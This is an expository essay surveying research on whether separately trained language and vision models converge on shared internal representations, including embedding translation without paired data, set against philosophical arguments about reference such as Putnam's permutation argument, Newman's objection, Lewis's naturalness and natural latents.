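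The second test compared models of different kinds. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For a photograph of a bridge, for example, they took the ten images nearest to it in a vision model and counted how many of their captions were among the ten nearest to the photograph's caption in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, but at most only about 16% of the neighbours matched, compared with about 1% expected by chance. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

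The main argument for expecting models to converge is that every task rules out some representations. A model that only has to recognise texts about rivers can ignore bacteria counts, but it can't ignore them if it also has to predict which swimmers will fall ill. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues add that larger models are more likely to find the best representation available, and that training favours simple solutions.

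This explains why the range of workable representations might shrink, but not why only one would remain. Even if one did, it might not describe the world accurately. Language models are trained to predict text, some of it false, so two models under the same pressure could converge on what people write about rivers, including their mistakes.

There is also a mathematical version of the argument, for an idealised world of separate events. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. For the best such learner, the product of the vectors for observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

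log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. The quantity is positive when they do so more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either, then the probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. A learner that sees only images and one that sees only sentences will end up with the same similarities.

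Research on colour gives this some support. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appeared near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represented colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive them. But the one-to-one condition fails for most of what people say. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and many different photographs fit the caption "a river". In another test, longer, more detailed captions brought the representations of vision and language models closer together, so missing information accounts for part of the gap.

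### Are only the neighbourhoods converging?

In the first major challenge, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives unrelated representations a score above zero, and that this score rises when the vectors have more entries relative to the number of inputs. A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations don't become more alike.

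To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold *t*, which unrelated models exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, a raw score *s* becomes

calibrated score = max( (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), 0 ).

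If shuffled captions produce a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 images and captions from the original test. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis in which models converge only in their local neighbourhoods. Since 0.45 is still a positive correlation, the result weakens the case for convergence in overall structure but does not rule it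 out.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more data and cast doubt even on the models' agreement about nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree on it because there is nothing better to choose. In a larger collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption that names the same make of car, so the two models disagree even though both choices are good.

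Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions as starting points and searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The table gives the overlap between one vision model and one language model.

| Neighbours counted | Among 1,024 pairs | Among 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| *k* = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The lower scores are still far above the chance level, which also falls as the collection grows. But identical representations would agree at every size of collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much higher overlaps in the same test, between 0.35 and 0.62. When *k* grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap between images and text stayed steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.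 They consider the broad agreement unsurprising because the images and text come from overlapping parts of the internet.

On this reading, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was fairly coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Among newer models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer went with greater similarity to vision models. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued.

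Koepke and colleagues' results for language models alone are the most relevant to models A and B. They gave six language models detailed captions of images and compared how each model ordered the distances between captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Models from different families gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So language models can agree with each other on fine detail where vision and language models don't. But the six models received the same captions and were probably trained on much of the same text.

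### A disagreement about standards

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict largely because they apply criteria of different strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest criterion they describe requires all distances to be equal in the two models. A weaker one requires the distances only to be proportional, which is equivalent to a perfect CKA score. A third, weaker again, requires only that the distances come in the same order, and a fourth, weaker than the third, requires only that each input has the same neighbours.

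Suppose three reports lie 2, 3 and 4 units apart in model A, and 20, 21 and 40 units apart in model B. The distances have the same order in both models, so every report has the same nearest neighbour in both. But the distances aren't proportional, so the models meet only the weaker criteria for similarity. Shi and colleagues arrange these criteria in a lattice, in which some criteria rank above others and some can't be ranked against each other. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models will meet the criteria at the top of the lattice, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

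They also question the calibration. The threshold for CKA depends on the layer where chance similarity is highest, and in some families of models that chance similarity grows with size faster than the raw score does. Calibrating the best score over all layers can then turn a rising trend into a falling one, as it did in the LLaMA-1 family, where the trend with model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Pythia family it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tried. They conclude that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

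That conclusion is modest, and their own results give reasons for caution. The LLaMA-1 trend rests on only three model sizes. In the BLOOMZ family, the trends depended on a small data-preparation step used by Huh and colleagues, which was to clip extreme values in the vectors. Without clipping, the trend in CKA at the middle layers changed from rising (0.70) to falling (−1.00), and the trend in neighbour overlap also reversed. Trends that change direction with such a choice can't yet support a general claim about where models are heading.

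Shi and colleagues show that when *k* is fixed, the comparison depends on finer distinctions as the collection grows, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own experiment, and the two groups differ mainly over what to conclude from it. Shi and colleagues also found that overlap doesn't always fall sharply. As collections grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, while copies of one language model trained from different random starting weights kept almost all of their overlap. The copies therefore agree on fine detail, but they also share a design and a training set.

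### Translating between models without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to convert one model's vectors into another's without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. The conversion then has to rely on similarities in how the two sets of vectors are arranged.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can find similar texts. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, all computed from different texts. Since no text appears in both sets, the method can't check its translations against correct answers during training. It relies on indirect tests:

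- A second network tries to tell the translated vectors from the target model's real ones, and training continues until it does badly.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new texts and looked for the nearest real vector among 8,192 candidates. The nearest vector belonged to the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when they removed either the round trip or the similarity test.

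The translations also preserved some of the meaning. For some pairs of models, the researchers could recover information about as many as 80% of a small set of company emails from the translated vectors alone. This is a security risk for anyone who stores vectors and assumes that nobody can read them.

The method had clear limits. Jha and colleagues trained it on questions and answers based on Wikipedia. On medical records, its accuracy between models built on different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Its accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

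A much simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), does at least as well. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then matches clusters between models by how similar each is to the others in its own model, much as one could match two unlabelled maps by the distances between towns. After 30 rounds, it uses the matched clusters to pair up texts roughly. It then looks for a rotation that carries one set of vectors onto the other, and refines it step by step. With 60,000 texts and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it found the right match 96% to 100% of the time. Dar reports occasional failures for one pair of models, where accuracy dropped to about 90%.

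Because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, this result suggests that the embedding models share more than local neighbourhoods. A translated vector was usually closer to the right target than to any other, which is enough to find the right text among thousands. But the match was far from exact, with an average similarity to the right target of only 0.49 to 0.71. Dar notes that these figures somewhat understate the similarity, because the method first removes the average vector.

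Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers applied the same approach to images and words in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025), matching averaged vectors for whole categories in small collections. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues aligned individual images and captions. They tested 21 combinations of vision and language models and measured the share of all captions that lay closer to an image than its true caption did. Random matching would give 0.5.

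| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random matching | 0.5 |
| Dar's method | 0.223 |
| Schnaus and colleagues' method | 0.154 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs | 0.0006 |

Among 1,000 captions, about 150 wrong ones would therefore lie closer to a typical image than the right one. This is enough to sort images into broad kinds. On a standard test with ten categories, the aligned models chose the correct category 47% of the time, against 10% by chance. Schnaus and colleagues call the alignment coarse, which fits what Koepke and colleagues found. A pair's CKA score also predicted how well the two models would align, even though Gröger and colleagues had found CKA unreliable as a sign that models converge as they get larger.

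These experiments show that the similarity between models isn't only an artefact of the scores, since a program wouldn't find the right text using a spurious similarity. They don't show that the shared arrangement of vectors reflects the world. Whether such an arrangement could determine what the vectors are about is a separate philosophical question.

### Where the similarity comes from

Separate models might have similar internal representations because they describe the same world. Other possible reasons are that they have similar designs, learned from the same text, or went through similar training. Huh and colleagues accept that researchers' habits may also contribute to the similarity, since many groups try to imitate human abilities and all favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

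Some of the evidence on design comes from the vec2vec experiments. Three of the embedding models used BERT, an older language model, as their base. Among these three, Jha and colleagues could find the right text 99% to 100% of the time without translating the vectors. Between models with different bases, untranslated vectors were useless for this. If the three also started from BERT's weights, they weren't fully separate models, so the evidence of convergence comes from the near-perfect translations between models with different bases, where accuracy was somewhat lower.

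Researchers have also tested similarity by moving activations, the intermediate vectors a network computes, from one model into another. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple fitted conversion to join the early layers of one vision model to the later layers of another. The combined network worked well, even though one model was trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Different training data therefore doesn't prevent compatibility. But both networks were of the same general type, and a fitted conversion can compensate for many differences. Koepke and colleagues note that later studies found models could be joined this way even when their internal representations weren't aligned.

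Two untrained networks, whose weights are random, can also score high on measures of similarity. Since they have learned nothing, the score must come from their design, the inputs or the measure itself. Shuffling the inputs wouldn't necessarily expose this, because two untrained networks that receive the same sentence both respond to the words in it. Training could replace this similarity with one based on what the models learned, but a high score between trained models is hard to interpret without knowing what untrained models would score.

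This makes the comparisons of images with captions more valuable, despite their low scores. A photograph and its caption share no pixels or words, so the inputs themselves can't easily produce a match. The models must have learned something that connects the two. What they learned could still reflect people's habits as much as the world, because people decide what to photograph and what to mention in a caption.

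Training methods also affect how similar two models' representations are. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. With plain training, none of the 48 pairs met their standard for matching neighbours or matching distances, however much data they used. When they added weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, the pairs matched reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks only partly followed this pattern. At the larger of two training sizes, they agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

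Experiments so far haven't separated convergence on the world from convergence on what people say about it. One way to do that would be to train models on text with a known error and see whether their representations still become similar. Suppose most web pages gave 50,000 as the safe limit for *E. coli*. Models A and B might then both place the report on sample 1, which has a count of 300, among the reports of clean water, and their similarity score could be just as high as if the limit had been correct.

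## Whether matching structure can pick out what is referred to

According to the structural account of reference, a rich enough pattern fits only one set of things, so the pattern itself determines what each representation is about. On this account, if models A and B arrange the river reports in the same sufficiently rich pattern, their representations are about the same samples. Two arguments count against this account. The mathematician Max Newman published one in 1928. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who devised Twin Earth, developed the other from 1976 onwards, and it can be stated using just three samples of water.

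### Shifting every referent by one place

Suppose the names *a*, *b* and *c* refer to samples 1, 2 and 3, and the state's limit is 126, so "contaminated" applies only to sample 1. We can reassign the names so that *a* refers to sample 2, *b* to sample 3 and *c* to sample 1. If we shift the general words in the same way, "contaminated" now applies only to sample 2.

| Expression | Usual assignment | Shifted assignment |
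|---|---|---|
| *a* | sample 1 | sample 2 |
| *b* | sample 2 | sample 3 |
| *c* | sample 3 | sample 1 |
| "is contaminated" | sample 1 | sample 2 |
| "has a higher count than" | 1 than 2, 1 than 3, 2 than 3 | 2 than 3, 2 than 1, 3 than 1 |

"*a* is contaminated" is true on both assignments, because *a* refers to sample 1 and "contaminated" applies to sample 1 on the usual assignment, and both shift to sample 2 on the other. "*b* is contaminated" is false on both, and "*a* has a higher count than *b*" is true on both. In general, if π is the shift, a thing *x* belongs to the extension of a word exactly when π(*x*) belongs to the shifted extension. So every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every longer sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every".

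The shift changes only what the words refer to. The water is the same, and sample 2 still has a count of 110. More measurements don't rule out the shifted assignment, because the shift also changes "has a count of", which now relates sample 2 to the number 300. Model A could therefore follow the usual assignment, model B the shifted one and the inspector a third, and all three would accept the same sentences.

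*The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) shows that, apart from trivial cases, a theory made true by one assignment of referents is made true by many, even with the same set of objects. Three samples allow six assignments of the names, and *n* objects allow *n*! (*n* factorial). *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh 2016) discusses an example of Putnam's in which there are exactly as many cats as cherries. Mapping every cat to a cherry then makes "cat" apply to cherries.

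The two assignments agree however the counts turn out if the shifted "contaminated" means "comes next after a sample with a count over 126". On the shifted assignment, "*a* is contaminated" is then true when sample 1, which comes just before sample 2, has a count over 126. This answers the objection that the assignments agree only as things actually are. Button describes a better objection by Vann McGee, which concerns things that might not have existed. If the laboratory had never drawn sample 2, *a* would refer to nothing on the shifted assignment, though sample 1 could still have been contaminated. This rules out many shifts, but not those among things that exist in all the same circumstances.

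Putnam meant the argument as a reduction to absurdity, as Button stresses, and didn't believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. His target was the view that the world consists mostly of objects independent of our minds and language, that true theories correspond to it, and that even an ideal theory could be false. Most of his critics accept the mathematics and look for something that rules out the unwanted assignments.

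### When no theory could be false

The argument also threatens the idea of a shared mistake. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, starts with a detective who says that "Jack the Ripper" did various things. The detective is partly guessing that such a person exists and partly deciding that the name will refer to whoever fits the description. This works because the words in the description already have referents. Lewis then asks what would happen if speakers introduced all their words this way, so that the words referred to whatever made their whole theory true. Any theory would then be true unless it contradicted itself or the world had too few things in it.

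Suppose the laboratory has swapped the labels on bottles 1 and 3, and the models and the inspector all accept "sample 1 is contaminated" and "sample 3 is clean". If their words referred to whatever made these sentences true, "sample 1" would refer to the water in bottle 3, and nobody would have made a mistake. Lewis compares this to a man who answers every counterexample to his theory by saying he meant his words in a sense that allows no counterexamples.

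Lewis concludes that something besides the aim of being right must constrain what words refer to. *Lewis on magnetism* emphasises that he was concerned more with whether a whole theory could be false than with what single words refer to. For agreement between models, the two issues are connected because the models can share an error only if something other than their agreement determines what they are talking about.

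### Newman's objection and shared geometry

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) responded to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. Newman used Russell's definition, on which two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that a relation holds between two members of one system exactly when the corresponding relation holds between their partners. For example, suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line if those two people know each other. The drawing and the group have the same structure, even though dots are nothing like people.

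Suppose all we know about some unperceived things is that *some* relation among them has a certain structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of members has such a relation, because we can always list the pairs needed and treat the list as a relation. So we learn only how many things there are. Demopoulos and Friedman add in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that the difficulty remains even when we know which objects are involved, because we still don't know which relation among them has the structure.

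Russell could reply that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation. Newman answered with an example of four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a structure that links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces that structure and isn't a mere list. This relation is trivial, so Russell might ask for an important one instead. But if we know only which pairs a relation links, we can't judge its importance. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation more directly, and he proposed closeness in space and time.

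Claims about shared geometry have the same problem. Suppose models A and B both place report 2 nearer to report 3 than to report 1. The claim that some relation among the samples has this pattern is almost empty, because it would be true whatever was in the river. If the models had put reports 1 and 3 together instead, some relation would have had that pattern too, perhaps the order in which a technician picked up the bottles. The claim that the models place reports closer together when their bacteria counts are closer is substantive, because it names a relation that anyone with the counts can check.

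Newman's objection doesn't undermine the measurements of similarity between models, because those compare two specified relations, distance in one model and distance in the other, and the scores can be low. The difficulty arises with the further claim that the shared pattern matches the world. But Huh and colleagues specify a relation in their mathematical argument, how often events occur together, so their claim has content, at least for the idealised world they describe.

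### Causes and "just more theory"

The shifted assignment does not fit how the names came into use. Somebody filled a bottle at the first spot on the river and labelled it "sample 1", and a report on that bottle reached the models and the inspector. No such chain of events connects the name "sample 1" with sample 2. Many philosophers would therefore accept an assignment only if it fits the causal connections between words and things, which would also rule out "cat" referring to cherries.

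The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* recounts that Putnam once thought causation determined what words refer to. He later replied that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". The theory consists of sentences, such as "sample 1 caused people to use the name *a*", and a shifted assignment of referents can reinterpret "caused" along with every other word. On that assignment, "caused" relates sample 2 to people's uses of *a*, and the sentence is still true, so adding it to what everyone accepts rules out no assignments.

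Lewis replies that this objection misunderstands what a constraint is. An assignment must respect the actual causes, rather than make the sentences of the causal theory true. Similarly, reinterpreting a notice that says a door is bolted doesn't unbolt the door. Button and Walsh make the same point about "cat". If causation does determine reference, then someone who reinterprets the word "causation" has misinterpreted it.

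Lewis grants that a sceptic can keep the dispute going forever by asking what the words in each new answer refer to. The answer may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the constraint it describes. He thinks Putnam's reply is tempting because people assume speakers decide how their words refer, since language depends on human convention. If speakers did decide this, every constraint on reference would be one more thing they say or think. Lewis takes the main lesson of the paradox to be that the assumption is false.

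This seems right, but it means nobody can establish shared reference by asking the models. Model B could accept every sentence of the causal theory, including "my word 'sample 1' goes back to the bottle from the bridge", even if the report it was given was about a different bottle.

Causal constraints also leave gaps, and Button describes two. First, they don't apply to things that have no effects, such as numbers. The number 126 doesn't cause anyone to use the numeral "126", so a causal constraint can't rule out an interpretation that changes only which numbers the numerals refer to. Second, it is hard to say which causal connections are appropriate. A typing error can cause a verdict of "contaminated" just as a high count can, which is the disjunction problem again.

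### Natural candidates for reference

Lewis preferred to treat causal connections as part of the descriptions that speakers attach to words, so he needed a different constraint. He adapted one from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists without being one. On Lewis's proposal, natural classes, whose members really are alike, are better candidates for reference than arbitrary collections, and natural properties are likewise better candidates than less natural ones. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would count having a negative charge as far more natural than the property of either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon. The correct assignment of referents strikes the best balance between making true what speakers accept and giving their words natural referents.

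Whether a property is natural does not depend on what anyone believes about it, so Lewis can again insist that naturalness is a constraint on reference and not more theory. The constraint also makes error possible, since the most natural assignment of referents may make some accepted sentences false.

Suppose we shift the names in the river case, but "contaminated" still applies to water with a count over 126. Then "*a* is contaminated" is false, because *a* now refers to sample 2. To make it true again, "contaminated" would have to apply to whatever follows a sample with a count over 126, which is a much less natural class. So naturalness counts against the shifted assignment.

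Naturalness doesn't settle every question of reference. If the parties accept only sentences about which samples are contaminated, swapping the referents of *b* and *c* leaves all of those sentences true, and one bottle of water is as natural a referent as another. A limit of 126 is also no more natural than a limit of 100. Lewis expects some indeterminacy of this kind and doesn't think a sensible realist should mind.

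A harder case is the legal sense of "contaminant", which covers anything in water other than water molecules. That class is arguably more natural than "water with a count over 126", yet it isn't what the inspector means. Lewis can answer that her use of the word outweighs the difference in naturalness, but he admits that the terms of the trade-off are vague. Button objects more basically that the proposal sounds like an article of faith. It is unclear how anyone could find out how natural a property is, and nothing guarantees that one assignment will be best.

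If Lewis is right, however, the same properties would be the best candidates for every speaker. Two models with no common training text, or a model and a person, could then refer to the same things without any shared history.

### When only one matching is possible

An irregular pattern may allow only one matching. Suppose each model represents the three reports as vectors, with distances proportional to the differences in the reports' counts: 190 between reports 1 and 2, 90 between 2 and 3, and 280 between 1 and 3. There are six ways to pair model A's three vectors with model B's, and only one preserves all the distances.

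Regular patterns allow more pairings. If sample 2 had a count of 160, the differences would be 140, 140 and 280, and a second pairing would also work, matching model A's vector for the dirtiest sample with model B's vector for the cleanest. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) describes how language models arrange the months in a circle. A perfectly even circle of twelve points matches a copy of itself in 24 ways, because the matching can start at any month and go round in either direction. Links to other words, such as "snow" or "harvest", would help to choose among these. Methods that translate between models without a dictionary rely on such irregularities.

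A regular pattern can also have a unique matching if it has a fixed starting point. Maddy and Väänänen (2023), in *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments*, set out a theorem that Richard Dedekind published in 1888. It concerns two collections, each consisting only of a first member and an endless line of successors that never loops back. Pairing the first members, then the second members, and so on matches the two collections completely, so any two versions of the natural numbers have the same structure. Button and Walsh point out that the numeral "27" could still refer to anything, because one can put any object in the place for 27, rearrange the rest, and get another version with the same structure.

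The same reasoning applies to models A and B. Let *f* be the unique matching from A's vectors to B's. Let *r*_A(*v*) be the sample that a vector *v* in model A is about, and define *r*_B in the same way for model B. The matching pairs vectors with the same referent if, for every *v*,

*r*_A(*v*) = *r*_B(*f*(*v*)).

Now apply the shift π to both sides:

π(*r*_A(*v*)) = π(*r*_B(*f*(*v*))).

The equation still holds and *f* hasn't changed, but every vector is now about a different sample. So the matching determines which vector in B corresponds to which vector in A, but not what either is about. Even the first equation is an assumption. The models on Earth and Twin Earth match perfectly, but on a causal theory their vectors for "water" are about different liquids.

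A defender of the structural account could skip the second model and match model A's vectors directly to the samples, but Newman's point would still apply, because the geometry alone doesn't determine which relation among the samples it represents. The distances between the vectors fit the differences in bacteria count only on the usual assignment. But suppose the water was at 12.8 °C in sample 1, 10.0 °C in sample 2 and 11.9 °C in sample 3. The temperature differences are then 1.9 degrees between samples 2 and 3, 0.9 between 3 and 1, and 2.8 between 2 and 1, which the same distances fit exactly on the shifted assignment. Temperature is at least as natural a property as a bacteria count.

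With three samples, it is easy to construct a case where a second natural relation fits the same geometry under a different assignment, but with thousands of inputs such a coincidence would be extraordinary. This is probably the best argument for the structural account, though it relies on naturalness as well as structure. Without some limit on which relations count, another will always fit.

### From shared geometry to meaning

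In a discussion of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that researchers move between two senses of "representation". In engineering, a representation is any internal encoding that a model can use. In philosophy, it has content, meaning that it is about something and can be wrong about it. Similarity measures compare encodings, so they can't show why an internal state is about one thing and not another that goes along with it, or distinguish a correct representation from an error. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, which is weaker than the claim that they converge on reality.

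Landau and Keren also say that better evidence would require researchers to identify which internal states carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and find out how later parts of the model use them. For the river reports, this might mean changing one internal state in model A and checking whether its advice about swimming changes, then comparing that advice with laboratory counts over many samples. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Landau and Keren allow that a system without an evolutionary history can acquire content by learning from feedback.

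Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent convergence in overall structure came from chance similarity. Landau and Keren are less convincing when they take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. Chance similarity is a statistical problem that Gröger and colleagues could correct for, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even if two models scored a perfect 1 on every measure.

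Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, are friendlier to shared geometry. They separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues run together:

1. Representations from different languages and media share a common structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is growing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is growing.
5. It represents reality at the most fundamental level.

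They accept the first claim, reject the fifth and take no position on the others. For the first, they survey studies of text, images, sound and brain recordings, and conclude from the simple conversions between these representations that their structures are nearly the same. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree only on broad categories, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong, at least for images and text.

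They observe, against the fifth claim, that "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English as in Portuguese, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", even though there are no dragons for the word to refer to. Other words may describe how the world affects us rather than how it is in itself. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to one that has been in cold.

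These examples show that a shared structure need not represent anything fundamental, or anything at all. They weaken the third claim less, since a structure could represent rivers accurately even if it also contains dragons. The third claim also matters most to an inspector who relies on two models. To investigate it, Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world in which the researchers control the underlying facts, generating images, sounds and descriptions from it, and checking whether separately trained models recover those facts.

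Ramidi and Scharp trace shared geometry to human experience. People encounter some things together, such as mountains and trails, so they use the words for them together and photograph them together. Models trained on the words or the pictures pick up the same pattern. Ramidi and Scharp propose that a model's words have their meanings because the patterns among words have this causal history. On this view, "dragon" can also have a meaning, as part of a system of words that people created through this process.

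The causal history protects this theory from the permutation argument. The shifted assignment preserves every pattern among the words but not the route from the first bottle to the name "sample 1". The theory also allows for shared error, since a mistake that people keep writing down has the kind of history that Ramidi and Scharp require.

Once some words have referents, geometry can help identify what other words refer to. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving Bender and Koller's octopus a camera. If it could find the conversion between its representations of images and those of the islanders' words, it could work out what the words refer to, and even produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. They also describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues on how children might learn words. A program started with a small set of words already linked to images, then had to match two new words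 with two new images using only their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters supplied the program's initial links, but the octopus would have to get its own from the camera, whose pictures are connected to coconuts because light from coconuts reached the lens.

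## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Matching the vectors of models A and B assumes that each concept in one model has a counterpart in the other, but it may not. Two agents can make the same predictions using different *latent variables*, the unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes. Agreement on predictions therefore doesn't show that the agents share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell associate this problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine. Their theorem on *natural latents* gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable must translate into the other's.

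### Two tests for a leak

Suppose a sewage pipe beside the river is equally likely to be leaking or intact. The inspector runs two quick tests on the water, and each gives the wrong result 10% of the time, independently of the other.

Model A explains the results by a hidden variable, the state of the pipe. In this model, the probability that both tests come out positive is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

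Model B has no variable for the pipe. It treats the first result as a fair coin toss and gives the second an 82% chance of matching it. The probability of two positives is then 0.5 × 0.82, which is also 0.41. Both models also assign the same probabilities to the other combinations, 0.41 for two negatives and 0.09 for each mixed result, so no number of paired tests could favour one model over the other.

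But model A's variable, the state of the pipe, is not a function of model B's variable, the result of the first test. When that test is positive, the pipe is leaking with probability 0.9 and sound with probability 0.1. An overseer who searched model B for the state of the pipe would find only a test result, which is wrong one time in ten.

### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the two test results. Each agent has a latent variable Λ that explains how the observables are related. The theorem uses two conditions.

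*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the observables reveal about each other. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that each observable is enough to determine the latent by itself. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent meets both conditions. The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Under that assumption, agent A's latent is guaranteed to be a function of agent B's, whichever mediating latent B uses, if and only if A's latent is natural.

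The argument that a natural latent is sufficient starts from the fact that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in A's model. They are also always equal in B's model, because the agents agree about the observables. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of B's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies, so each value of B's latent goes with exactly one value of A's. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar*, a post about a related theorem, compares the mediator to a pipe between the observables. If the same information appears at both ends and there is no other route, it must have passed through the pipe.

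Redundancy is also necessary, because B could use X₁ as its latent, just as model B uses the first test. X₁ counts as a mediator because once we know it, observing it again tells us nothing more about X₂. A's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. B could also have used X₂, so A's latent must be a function of X₂ too. The state of the pipe fails this requirement because a single test doesn't determine it.

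The theorem has to assume mediation for A's latent because it can't derive it. As a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post on the theorem pointed out, a constant is a function of anything, so a constant latent would translate into every other agent's terms and convey nothing.

The guarantee also covers translation in only one direction. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are batches of 15 tests each. The majority result is wrong in about one batch in 30,000, so the state of the pipe is now very nearly a natural latent. If model B uses the whole first batch as its latent, we can infer the state of the pipe from it almost without error. But model B's latent also records which individual tests were positive, and the state of the pipe doesn't determine that. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information.

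### Gases, coins and approximate concepts

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring any one small region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant region, so the temperature approximately mediates between the two regions. An agent that had never heard of temperature but could fully explain how distant regions are related would have to represent it in some form.

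Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy before anyone sees it and none once it is known.

To show how the errors add up, they use the example of Carol, who has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because either batch usually reveals it. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

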